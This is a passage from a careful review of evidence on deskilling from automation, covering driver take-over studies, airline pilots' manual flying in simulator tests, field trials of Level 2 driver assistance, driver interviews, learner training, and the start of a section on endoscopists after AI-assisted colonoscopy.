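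The use of simulators probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Drivers know they can't be hurt in a simulator, so they may take more risks, and they have fewer cues from the car's movement to guide their steering. Researchers can also stage events in a simulator that would be too dangerous to stage ethically on a road, typically a broken-down vehicle ahead while the driver is travelling at more than 100 km/h, so simulator studies tend to use harder tests. Eriksson and colleagues compared the two settings directly and found that drivers took an average of 1.4 seconds longer to take over in the simulator than on the road. Simulators generally show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

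The length of the automated drive also matters. Pipkorn's finding that drivers prompted to take back control do about as well as those driving manually covers automated spells of under 15 minutes. Two experiments with longer drives, one comparing 10 minutes with an hour and the other 25 minutes with 50, found worse driving after the longer spell, including higher sideways accelerations and more collisions or losses of control. Drowsiness is one possible reason. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* adds that the changes seen over ten minutes in a simulator might take longer to appear in a real car. A quarter of an hour on a track may therefore be too short to reveal a problem that would appear on a motorway commute.

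### An hour of automation and a year of it

The longest of these automated drives lasted about an hour. A competent driver does not forget how to steer in that time, or relearn it in the next 10 km. When drivers brake late or follow too closely in these experiments, they are out of the loop or showing an aftereffect of the automated drive, rather than losing skill.

Good results cannot rule out deskilling either. Pipkorn and colleagues accepted only people who had driven at least 5,000 km in the previous year, and Lee's participants drove between 3,000 and 18,000 miles a year. These were sensible choices for studying take-overs, but they leave out the drivers of most interest here, those who have let the car do nearly all the steering for a year. A project at UMass is now combining existing data with simulator tests to study how automation changes the way drivers anticipate hazards, and its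 researchers write that these changes "are not yet fully understood".

The road-work zone could be a good test of deskilling because it requires fine steering, it is not dangerous, and drivers reach it with their hands already on the wheel. Researchers could use it to compare drivers who had used automation for a year with similar drivers who had not.

Timing the test would be awkward, however, because the German drivers needed about 10 km to return to their usual following distance after an automated drive. The test could not come before then, but a warm-up of that length would let rusty drivers recover. Having participants return the next morning and drive into the cones almost at once would avoid both problems, as long as they did not drive themselves to the track.

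## Simulator tests and surveys of airline pilots

Airline pilots regularly take simulator tests under an examiner who works to a written standard and can switch off the automation. Most motorists never take another driving test once they have a licence, so anyone studying how a year of automation has affected their driving must recruit volunteers and devise a test. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested pilots at one large European airline, where pilots had four simulator sessions a year.

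Airliners became highly automated long before cars did. Screens began to replace dials in the late 1970s, and computers that manage a whole route followed in the 1980s. In a 1998 Australian survey that Gillen (2010) cites in *Diminishing Skills?*, 43 per cent of pilots said their manual flying had declined since they moved to advanced aircraft. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warned in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) that crews might no longer have the skills to react when automation failed. But there was little objective evidence of skill loss when Ebbatson (2009) wrote *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University in England.

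### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, about 73 per cent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. Each pilot spent about five hours in the experiment, which used a NASA simulator and an airport that most of the pilots had never flown into. A co-pilot who worked with the researchers carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

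The pilots flew with three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot flew the aircraft. At the middle level, the pilots steered by hand but followed the flight director, a marker on the main display that shows where to point the aircraft, while an autothrottle managed the engines. At the lowest level, they flew on raw data, working out each correction from the basic instruments without autopilot or flight director.

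Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned height, or let a course needle reach the end of its scale. The table shows the number of errors out of the number of assignments. The localiser and glide slope are radio beams that mark the runway's centre line and the correct descent path. In a missed approach, the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away.

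| Phase and assignment | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: height | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: localiser | not tested | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: glide slope | not tested | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | not tested | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
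| Approach: height | not tested | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | not tested | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | not tested | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: height | not tested | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Pilots flying by hand rarely left their course. They missed more speed targets during the arrival than the autopilot did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots misunderstood how the autothrottle behaves without the autopilot. The only significant difference was poorer speed control during the missed approach, when pilots are busiest. Casner and colleagues list the 12 speed errors from that phase under raw data in their table, as here, but write in the text that pilots did worse with the flight director.

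The pilots did well for people who seldom practised. Eleven of the 16 said they sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two said they ever switched off the flight director as well. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were rusty but largely intact. With only 16 participants and wide error limits, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss.

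The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, by tuning radio beacons and following a chart. All 16 said they had learned this thoroughly in training, and none had kept it up. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But only one pilot finished without an error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and seven misjudged where to abandon it by two nautical miles or more. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach. Four read aloud the chart's instruction to descend and then did not descend.

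Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that normally alerts pilots to instrument faults, then made instruments fail. They made one altimeter lag, skewed one heading indicator and then blocked the sensors that supply every airspeed reading in the cockpit.

| Fault | Noticed | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their assigned height |
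| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. At the first stall warning, which shakes the control column when the aircraft is flying too slowly to stay up safely, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added power. One pilot set off the warning 13 times before resolving the problem.

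Casner and colleagues expected that pilots who mentally followed the computer's navigation would keep their own navigation skills. About every two minutes, they asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 per cent of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76).

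The result fits the idea that attentive supervision preserves a skill. But pilots whose minds wander in the cockpit probably also concentrate less in a test, regardless of how much skill they have lost. The experiment tested 16 pilots and had no results from before they used automation, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. It does show that flying more than 600 hours a year with a computer doing the navigation did not keep most of these pilots good at navigating without it.

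### Recent practice and precise flying

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, measured hand control more finely by recording how far 126 pilots strayed from the localiser and glide slope. The pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich on raw data, in gusty wind with cloud down to 270 feet. The autopilot and flight director failed about eight minutes before touchdown. The airline chose the pilots at random rather than relying on volunteers, who may be unusually confident.

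Short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320, and long-haul pilots flew the larger A340. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same flights, lists the groups' averages.

| Group | Pilots | Age | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school | Total flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 3,438 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 7,204 |
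| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 11,276 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 3.5 | 24.4 | 14,969 |

Long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and fleet was the strongest predictor of performance. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school. Age cannot be the main reason for the difference, because rank and age had only minor effects and the long-haul first officers were younger than the short-haul captains.

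The 2014 paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, which apparently covers an early part of the same data, shows how much this mattered. It compares 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Licensing rules allow pilots to stray by at most one dot on the scale that shows their distance from each beam. Seven captains (26 per cent) and two first officers (7 per cent) broke that limit at least once. The captains' typical error was more than twice as large as the first officers'. The captains also varied much more, so some of them still flew very well on three or four landings a month.

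In preliminary data from this project, long-haul captains also made more stick movements than short-haul first officers and more often corrected pitch and roll at the same time. In the full sample, pilots who mostly corrected them one at a time stayed closer to the beams. This resembles Bainbridge's contrast between the expert who makes a few well-judged adjustments and the novice who keeps correcting.

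*The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010) is the journal version of an experiment from Ebbatson's thesis. The 66 volunteers all flew the Boeing 737 for a British low-cost airline. They flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, and low cloud at the end forced them to abandon the landing. On average, they had flown 25 flights in the past month but had made only three long approaches by hand.

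An examiner judged 78 per cent of these pilots to be flying at the standard the airline wanted and 22 per cent to be tolerable but weak. How well they flew, and especially how well they held their speed, depended more on how much they had flown by hand recently than on how much they had done so earlier in their careers.

The agreement between the two experiments is more convincing because they have different weaknesses, so a bias that could explain one result would not easily explain the other. Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same type of aircraft, but they had some choice about how often to fly by hand, and good pilots may choose to do so more often. In the Airbus study, route length largely determined how often pilots landed, but the aircraft differed.

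Ebbatson's pilots had also just spent four hours in the simulator on their annual licence check, which all of them passed. That warm-up may have helped them fly better than they would have after an unexpected failure on an ordinary flight.

### Thirty pilots and their own opinion of themselves

Gillen tested pilots without that warm-up. Thirty pilots from US airlines flew five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing: a take-off, an instrument landing approach, a holding pattern, a missed approach and an engine failure during take-off. A check pilot graded each from 1 to 5, with 4 meaning the standard for a US airline transport licence. Average grades ranged from below 2.4 for the holding pattern to 3.2 for the take-off, all below the licence standard.

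Before these results, Gillen had asked the same pilots whether they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data alone. Fifty-three per cent strongly agreed that they could, 47 per cent somewhat agreed and nobody disagreed. Gillen concludes that they had a false sense of confidence.

A grade of 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, so a pilot who earned it could fly the manoeuvre, though not to licence standard. Among these pilots, 79 per cent agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 per cent said that flying a highly automated aircraft had worsened their manual flying. Pilots seem to notice a decline but underestimate its size, so their self-ratings are a poor guide to who needs practice.

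Gillen found no significant difference between the 12 pilots of large, mostly long-haul aircraft and the 18 pilots of smaller ones, which conflicts with the Airbus result. Gillen explains this by two effects cancelling out, since pilots of smaller aircraft landed more often while pilots of larger ones had more years on older, less automated aircraft. That may be right, but groups this small, graded on a five-point scale, could also fail to show a real difference. The Airbus study had four times as many pilots and a continuous measure, so it is the better guide.

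### Have these pilots forgotten?

These researchers compared groups of pilots at a single point in time and did not test the same pilots before and after years of flying with automation. A gap between groups could therefore have several causes besides forgetting.

The difference in aircraft may explain part of the gap between A340 and A320 pilots. An A340 weighs more than four times as much as an A320, and its inertia carries it further before a correction takes effect. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, that the same licence limits apply to both, and that extra inertia might even help in gusty wind. These points are reasonable, but they don't establish how much of the gap comes from the aircraft. Retesting pilots who move from one fleet to the other would give a better estimate, especially if each pilot flew both simulators.

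Everyone in the 2014 comparison had four simulator sessions a year, but the captains' last two had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers' had included manual flying. Some of the captains' larger errors may therefore reflect their recent training as well as their roster.

The comparison also measures the effect of rare landings more directly than the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots seldom land because their flights are long, and they would seldom land in an old aircraft either. Automation instead reduces practice by taking over part of each flight. Veillette (1995), an older study summarised by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison. Airline pilots used to automated flight decks strayed significantly further from the ideal path than pilots used to conventional ones. The two groups might have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent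 with the landing counts.

Some pilots may never have built the skill. More than half of Gillen's pilots had either never flown an aircraft with conventional instruments or had last done so over ten years earlier, and 46 per cent had spent two years or less on such aircraft. Someone who learned raw-data flying briefly at flight school and then moved straight to automated airliners could score 2.4 without having forgotten much.

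This explanation fits the long-haul captains less well. They averaged about 12,000 hours on aircraft types other than the one they now flew, and at this airline the A320 usually comes before the A340 in a pilot's career. Most of them had probably once landed as often as the short-haul pilots did. If so, forgetting is the more likely explanation for their weaker flying, although nobody recorded how well they flew back then.

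### Practising in the simulator

Airlines rely on simulator training to maintain pilots' manual skills. In 2019 the United States, Canada, Peru and Trinidad and Tobago described the American rules in *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, a paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, requires airline pilots to practise slow flight, flying arrivals and departures by hand, coping with unreliable airspeed readings, and recovering from a bounced landing, a full stall and other losses of control.

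The paper's main evidence of a problem is a count of accidents from 2009 to 2016 that involved managing the aircraft's flight path. Errors in manual flying caused or contributed to 92 per cent of them. This is a reason to train pilots well, but it is weak evidence of deskilling. Surprise, tiredness or poor initial training can also cause such errors, and the count leaves out flights on which pilots took over by hand and landed safely.

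There is little evidence on whether the training works. In Casner's experiment, seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would teach pilots to recognise those and little else. Ebbatson's result is also discouraging, because 22 per cent of pilots flew weakly minutes after passing a licence check. Neither study tested whether more hand-flying in the simulator would help, or how often pilots would need it.

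### Practising on ordinary flights

Regulators also want pilots to fly by hand with passengers on board. An FAA circular advises airlines to give pilots more opportunities for manual flight and to avoid overly prescriptive automation policies, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a report in the aviation training press. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency updated its bulletin in June 2025 and recommends that pilots assess the risks before flying manually.

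Many pilots still avoid hand-flying. Halldale describes a survey in which the consultancy International Development of Technology questioned heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines. The consultancy's president, Sunjoo Advani, presented it in 2025 in work with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Respondents wrote that pilots fear showing up in flight data monitoring, which airlines use to check recorded flights for deviations from normal limits. Some said that many airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying on passenger flights. Others said that inexperienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, though they need the practice more.

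These comments came from managers, and the survey did not count how many line pilots agreed. Managers also have reasons to describe their own airline favourably. All the European respondents said they knew how proficient their pilots were at manual flying, but Advani questioned some of those answers. Across all the airlines, 30 per cent admitted to limited knowledge. Advani planned an anonymous follow-up for 2026.

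Pilots may still fear monitoring, because those who rarely fly by hand are more likely to stray outside the limits and attract attention. Avoiding manual flight protects their record in the short run but makes their next attempt worse. An airline could weaken the incentive to avoid it by treating small deviations during declared practice as training data.

In the Ebbatson and Airbus studies, pilots with more recent practice flew better, which is evidence that ordinary flights maintain the skill. The kind of practice probably matters too. Casner and colleagues doubt that steering by hand while following the flight director keeps instrument scanning sharp, since the flight director interprets the instruments for the pilot. A pilot who switches off the autopilot on every approach but never the flight director could still struggle to fly on raw instrument data.

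Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes a programme that combines simulator exercises with manual flying on ordinary flights in safe conditions. The programme has not been tested in a trial. Airlines could run one without much new equipment by asking randomly chosen pilots to fly several raw-data approaches a month for a year. Examiners could then compare these pilots with the others on an unannounced approach at the start of a simulator session, which every pilot already attends.

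Dependence on automation was still on the agenda of ICAO's flight operations panel in 2025, according to a 2026 conference paper from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations.

Practising manual flying with passengers on board has its own risk, as an accident described in Ebbatson's thesis shows. The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in fairly mild weather chose to fly the approach by hand. They had not selected the right mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly high. They switched the flight director off and continued on raw data. The aircraft oscillated around the correct path, lost too much speed and landed so nose-high that its tail hit the runway. British investigators reported in 2002 that the pilot's inadequate manual flying skill was a significant contributory factor.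 A pilot in that position needs to have practised raw-data flying in a simulator before trying it with passengers.

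## Field trials and interviews with users of driver assistance

Motorists do not take regular tests as pilots do, so researchers studying how months of driver assistance affect them have to film them on ordinary trips or interview them.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) lists years of recordings from production cars, including a long-running MIT project and studies of people using Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise. Researchers have used these recordings to work out when drivers switch the system on and off, where they look, and how they recover after a handover. Nearly all of this work concerns driving with the system on or just after it goes off, and hardly anyone has studied how the same people drive without assistance.

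### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, and MIT's AgeLab lent volunteers around Boston a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers within the lane. Each volunteer had about 90 minutes of training and then drove the car as their own, using the assistance as they liked. Cameras recorded the trips, and trained coders reviewed the motorway footage second by second.

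Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported on the first ten drivers in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They counted a driver as disengaged when the driver was handling a phone or the car's electronics, or had both hands off the wheel. Disengagement grew over the month with Pilot Assist, but with adaptive cruise control alone it stayed at or below its level in manual driving.

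The team then recruited 19 more drivers and added eating, grooming, reading and reaching for things to the list of distractions. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared the three resulting groups. The table uses the detailed figures from the report version, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024).

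| Group | Weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist | Time distracted, driving by hand | Time distracted, Pilot Assist | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) |
| A | 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) |
| B | 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) |
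| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| C | 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |

If drivers are distracted a fifth of the time, the odds of distraction are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the odds with Pilot Assist divided by the odds when driving by hand, so a ratio above 1 means more distraction with Pilot Assist. Where the interval includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

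Groups A and B seem to have started cautiously and relaxed later. From the first two weeks, drivers in Group C were distracted about a third of the time when using Pilot Assist, twice as often as when they did the steering.

The figures for groups A and B come from very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for roughly 36 minutes in total, so their 24.7 per cent amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar tasks. Drivers who disliked the system may also have stopped using it by then, leaving the more trusting ones in the sample.

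Group C provides most of the data, but it differed from the other groups. Its members had to drive at least 100 miles of highway a week, their training emphasised the systems' benefits rather than their limitations, and Volvo had updated the software twice. Reagan and colleagues suspect that this group relaxed sooner because its members often drove on roads where the system works well, but they cannot separate this from the effects of the other differences.

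According to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), made after the researchers found errors in their video coding, drivers in the trial were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. The later report gives a ratio of 17.4 for group A, but that ratio compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in weeks 3 and 4. The increase since the first fortnight was 9.6-fold. Both figures depend on less than four minutes of hands-off driving, and the interval around 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88. Group B almost never let go of the wheel.

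Reminders may help. Group A's average hands-off spell with Pilot Assist grew from 5.4 seconds in the first fortnight to 11.1 in the second, while group C's stayed at about 4. Volvo had made the warning to hold the wheel more urgent before group C started, and its representatives think this partly explains the difference.

These drivers had hardly any opportunity to lose skill. They steered for themselves, with or without adaptive cruise control, for about 77 per cent of the motorway time analysed, and the average driver used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in the whole month. Their distraction and loose grip are behavioural adaptation, which is relevant to whether a driver would be ready to take over. The trial did not measure how well anyone steered.

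### Bringing the drivers back after six weeks

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, came closer to testing skill because they repeated their measurements after weeks of use. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, they trained 30 people with no experience of automation, each on one of five Level 2 cars. Each person drove two stretches of highway, one more demanding than the other, both by hand and with the automation on. They repeated the drives after commuting in the car for six to eight weeks.

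The researchers measured mental workload with a detection response task, in which a driver responds to a small signal that appears every few seconds, and slower responses suggest a higher workload. On this measure, drivers had a higher workload with the automation on than off, which Strayer and colleagues think may mean the drivers were paying more attention to the road. After the weeks of commuting, workload with the automation on had fallen, but only on the easier highway. Recordings of brain activity did not show the same pattern.

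The fall in workload on simple interstates is the firmer finding. A new user who responds slowly may be busy with the dashboard rather than the traffic. According to Reagan and colleagues' summary, two journal papers by members of the same team also found that workload was about the same with and without automation on the first drives, but later fell on simple interstates.

During the commuting weeks, drivers used the automation more than 70 per cent of the time, but less when the driving was demanding. The cars issued more warnings as the weeks went on. Drivers took up more side tasks too, whether or not the automation was on. Strayer and colleagues suggest that people were simply getting comfortable in the car. The same probably happened in the IIHS trial, where the odds of distraction during manual driving rose by 39 per cent in group A and 53 per cent in group C. Comparing the first and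 second fortnights with Pilot Assist therefore overstates the automation's effect.

The AAA study had most of what an unassisted test needs, since the same people drove the same roads by hand before and after weeks of using automation. But the researchers measured how hard the drivers were working, not how steadily they held the lane or how well they judged a gap. With 30 people, they might have missed a loss of skill anyway. Tatel's averages imply a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations in accuracy after two months without regular practice. A before-and-after comparison needs more than 50 people to detect a change of that size reliably, if scores on the two drives are moderately correlated. Any loss among the AAA drivers should have been smaller, and so harder to detect, because they had years of experience and still did nearly a third of their driving by hand.

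### Switching the assistance off

Few trials keep recording drivers after the assistance is switched off. Khattak, Brijs and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural Response to Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS)*, did this with 18 drivers in Belgium and 14 in Vietnam. The cars recorded risky events per 100 km for three weeks without assistance, six weeks with it, and three more weeks after the researchers switched it off. Driving was safer with the assistance on, though the gain varied by country and type of behaviour. Once it was off, many drivers went back to their old habits.

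This is weak evidence about deskilling, although it seems reassuring that the drivers ended up no worse than they started. *A Comparative Study of Factors Influencing ADAS Acceptance in Belgium and Vietnam* (Brijs, Vu and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, describes a package of collision warnings, warnings about following too closely, and lane-keeping assistance. If the field trial used the same package, the drivers still did nearly all the driving themselves and lost hardly any practice. Counts of risky events also reflect a driver's style as much as their ability.

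No field study published by December 2026 appears to have tested how well long-term users of partial automation drive without it. A British government review supports this. In *Evidence review exploring human factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026) screened 6,210 papers published since 2017 and kept 59 on Level 2 systems. The full version, the Department for Transport's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, has chapters on drivers' understanding, trust and loss of attention, and on possible remedies, but none on long-term effects on driving skill.

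Updates to the system, as well as the difficulty of finding volunteers, would make a year-long study hard to run. Volvo twice changed how Pilot Assist behaved while IIHS was collecting data, and manufacturers now send such updates over the air. Researchers could easily finish with a different system from the one they started with, so they would need to record every change.

### What drivers believe they have lost

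Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers aged 19 to 78 by telephone. Some felt they had become worse at braking, steering and, above all, parking. One man said his wife had been unhappy with a loan car that had no reversing camera, because she could no longer park it properly. Another driver said, "I can't imagine parking without the rear-view camera".

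The interview questions covered trust, changes in use, advantages and drawbacks, and other people's mistakes. None asked directly about skill, so people raised the subject themselves, which makes their accounts more convincing. It also means the interviews can't show how common loss of skill was, and Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios do not say how many of the 60 reported it.

These accounts describe different problems. The woman with the loan car may have lost the skill of judging distance from her mirrors, which would be deskilling. Another driver stopped just short of a pole in their son's car, having forgotten that it had no parking sensors. A third, used to blind-spot warnings, would assume the lane was clear when an older car gave no signal. The last two were relying on warnings the cars could not give, and a few trips in the older car might correct that habit. Interviews cannot reliably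 distinguish such a habit from a lost skill, but a parking test repeated over several days could.

Parking may dominate the reports because drivers notice when they get worse at it. Someone who always parks with a camera notices immediately on borrowing a car without one. Hardly anyone finds out how well they would steer if lane centring failed at speed, so a loss of that skill could go unnoticed. The sample also made reports about parking more likely, since 74 per cent of participants drove mostly in cities and most had owned their current car for less than two years. Some had barely used the systems, because the researchers required only that a participant's car be fitted with them.

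Other interviewees described behavioural adaptation. One used to drive about 10 km/h below the limit but set adaptive cruise control to the limit. Another stopped at traffic lights, could not remember how, and then realised that the cruise control had been on. At other times the same driver approached a red light with no car ahead for the system to follow, noticed that the car was not slowing, and had to brake hard. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios argue that such a driver ultimately loses the skill of keeping a safe distance, but the evidence they quote shows changed choices and lapses of attention. Only one of the authors coded the interviews, and they acknowledge that people may misremember or not be fully candid.

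The AA's *Is in-car tech making us worse drivers?* reports a similar pattern from a much larger British poll, in which 40 per cent of 13,481 AA members thought reliance on in-car technology had made driving worse. Only 49 per cent felt very confident driving without parking sensors, compared with about two-thirds without lane-keeping assistance. The 40 per cent were judging drivers in general, and people who feel nervous without sensors may never have parked well. Pilots were right that their own flying had declined, though they underestimated by how much, but nobody has checked drivers' opinions against a test.

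### People who stopped driving

An Austrian team led by Alexander Meschtscherjakov at the University of Salzburg studied deskilling in drivers who had spent time away from driving. *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports an online survey in which "initial skilling" dominated deskilling, meaning that the gain from early driving experience outweighed the loss from disuse. SECAN-Lab's *Driver Questionniares* appears to describe the same survey. It compares frequent drivers with people who had resumed driving after a long break, using questions adapted from two standard questionnaires on driving errors and skills.

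If the result holds, someone who learned to drive well before buying an automated car has less to fear than someone who never did. But the respondents rated themselves, and their break from driving had nothing to do with automation. They had stopped altogether, like the laboratory volunteers who left a tracking task for a year. In scilog's *When the autopilot hands over to the human driver*, Meschtscherjakov explains that people with little recent practice felt fairly sure of the traffic rules but less sure of their physical control in dangerous situations, and were uncomfortable with manoeuvres such as overtaking a lorry. In the laboratory, by contrast, steering outlasts procedures. Overtaking also takes judgement and confidence, so the drivers' discomfort may reflect a loss of confidence more than a loss of control.

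The team also interviewed pilots and proposed that drivers adopt some of their habits, such as regular hours of manual control. Meschtscherjakov suggested a points scheme that would reward people for driving themselves at night or in heavy rain. Practice in these conditions is useful, but the scheme would need some care because it would encourage out-of-practice drivers to seek them out.

### Learners who start with automation

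Most of the drivers in these studies learned to drive without lane centring. Learners who start with it risk never acquiring the skill, rather than losing it. One of the Australian interviewees raised this unprompted, saying that new drivers should first learn to manage without the systems.

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) commissioned *Einfluss zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung auf Fahrkompetenz und Fahrkompetenzerwerb* (Weißgerber, Grattenthaler and Hoffmann, 2019), a report on the influence of increasing vehicle automation on driving skills and their acquisition. The researchers reviewed the literature and held a workshop with driving instructors' associations, scientists and experienced drivers. They did not test any learners, so their conclusions are expert judgement.

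Weißgerber and colleagues advise against learning to drive only with systems that continuously steer or control speed, because the learner might not acquire the skill. They extend this advice to people who have just passed their test, since they are still learning. They are more hopeful about Level 1 assistance. A beginner who has to steer, watch the mirrors and manage the speed all at once is easily overloaded, and adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance could take over one part of the task while the learner works on the rest. The researchers could not say when to introduce such aids or how much of the lesson to give them, because nobody has described well enough how people learn to drive. For experienced drivers, they expect Level 2 and 3 systems to erode physical control skills at different rates, and say it is unclear how far the loss can be reversed.

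For *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies*, Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) interviewed 14 instructors who had taught courses on assistance systems in four European countries. The instructors wanted novices to learn basic driving skills before the systems, and then to move from theory to a practice track to the road. They also said their courses made drivers more confident and less likely to rely too much on the automation, though instructors are not neutral judges of their own teaching.

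The research gap on learners would be easier to fill than the one on experienced drivers, because all learners have to take a driving test. A driving school could randomly assign pupils to have lane-keeping assistance on or off in their early lessons, then compare how the two groups drive without it on the day of the test. A second unassisted drive a year later would matter more, because some of the new drivers would have spent the year steering for themselves and others would have let the car do it.

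## Hospital records and randomised trials of AI assistance

Doctors are easier to test without automation than drivers are, because hospitals record what each doctor finds in each patient, and a clinic can work for a day without the software that helps doctors read images.

### Four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor trained in the procedure) passes a camera along the large bowel and looks for growths. Some growths are adenomas, which can become cancerous, so the endoscopist removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI detection software marks anything in the live camera picture that resembles a growth.

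Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial in which the equipment switched the AI on automatically on some dates and left it off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the introduction and three months after it (8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022). They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when the doctors were getting used to the software.

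The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 21 per cent of the starting rate. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later 648 patients, 39 more than they did.

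The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to turn into cancer, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). If the endoscopists were missing more growths, the additional ones they missed were probably less dangerous.

### What else changed that winter

The trial randomised the use of AI within the same months, but patients could not be randomised to autumn or winter, so anything else that changed around December 2021 might explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study, and lists trends over time, the season and a changing mix of patients as other possible explanations.

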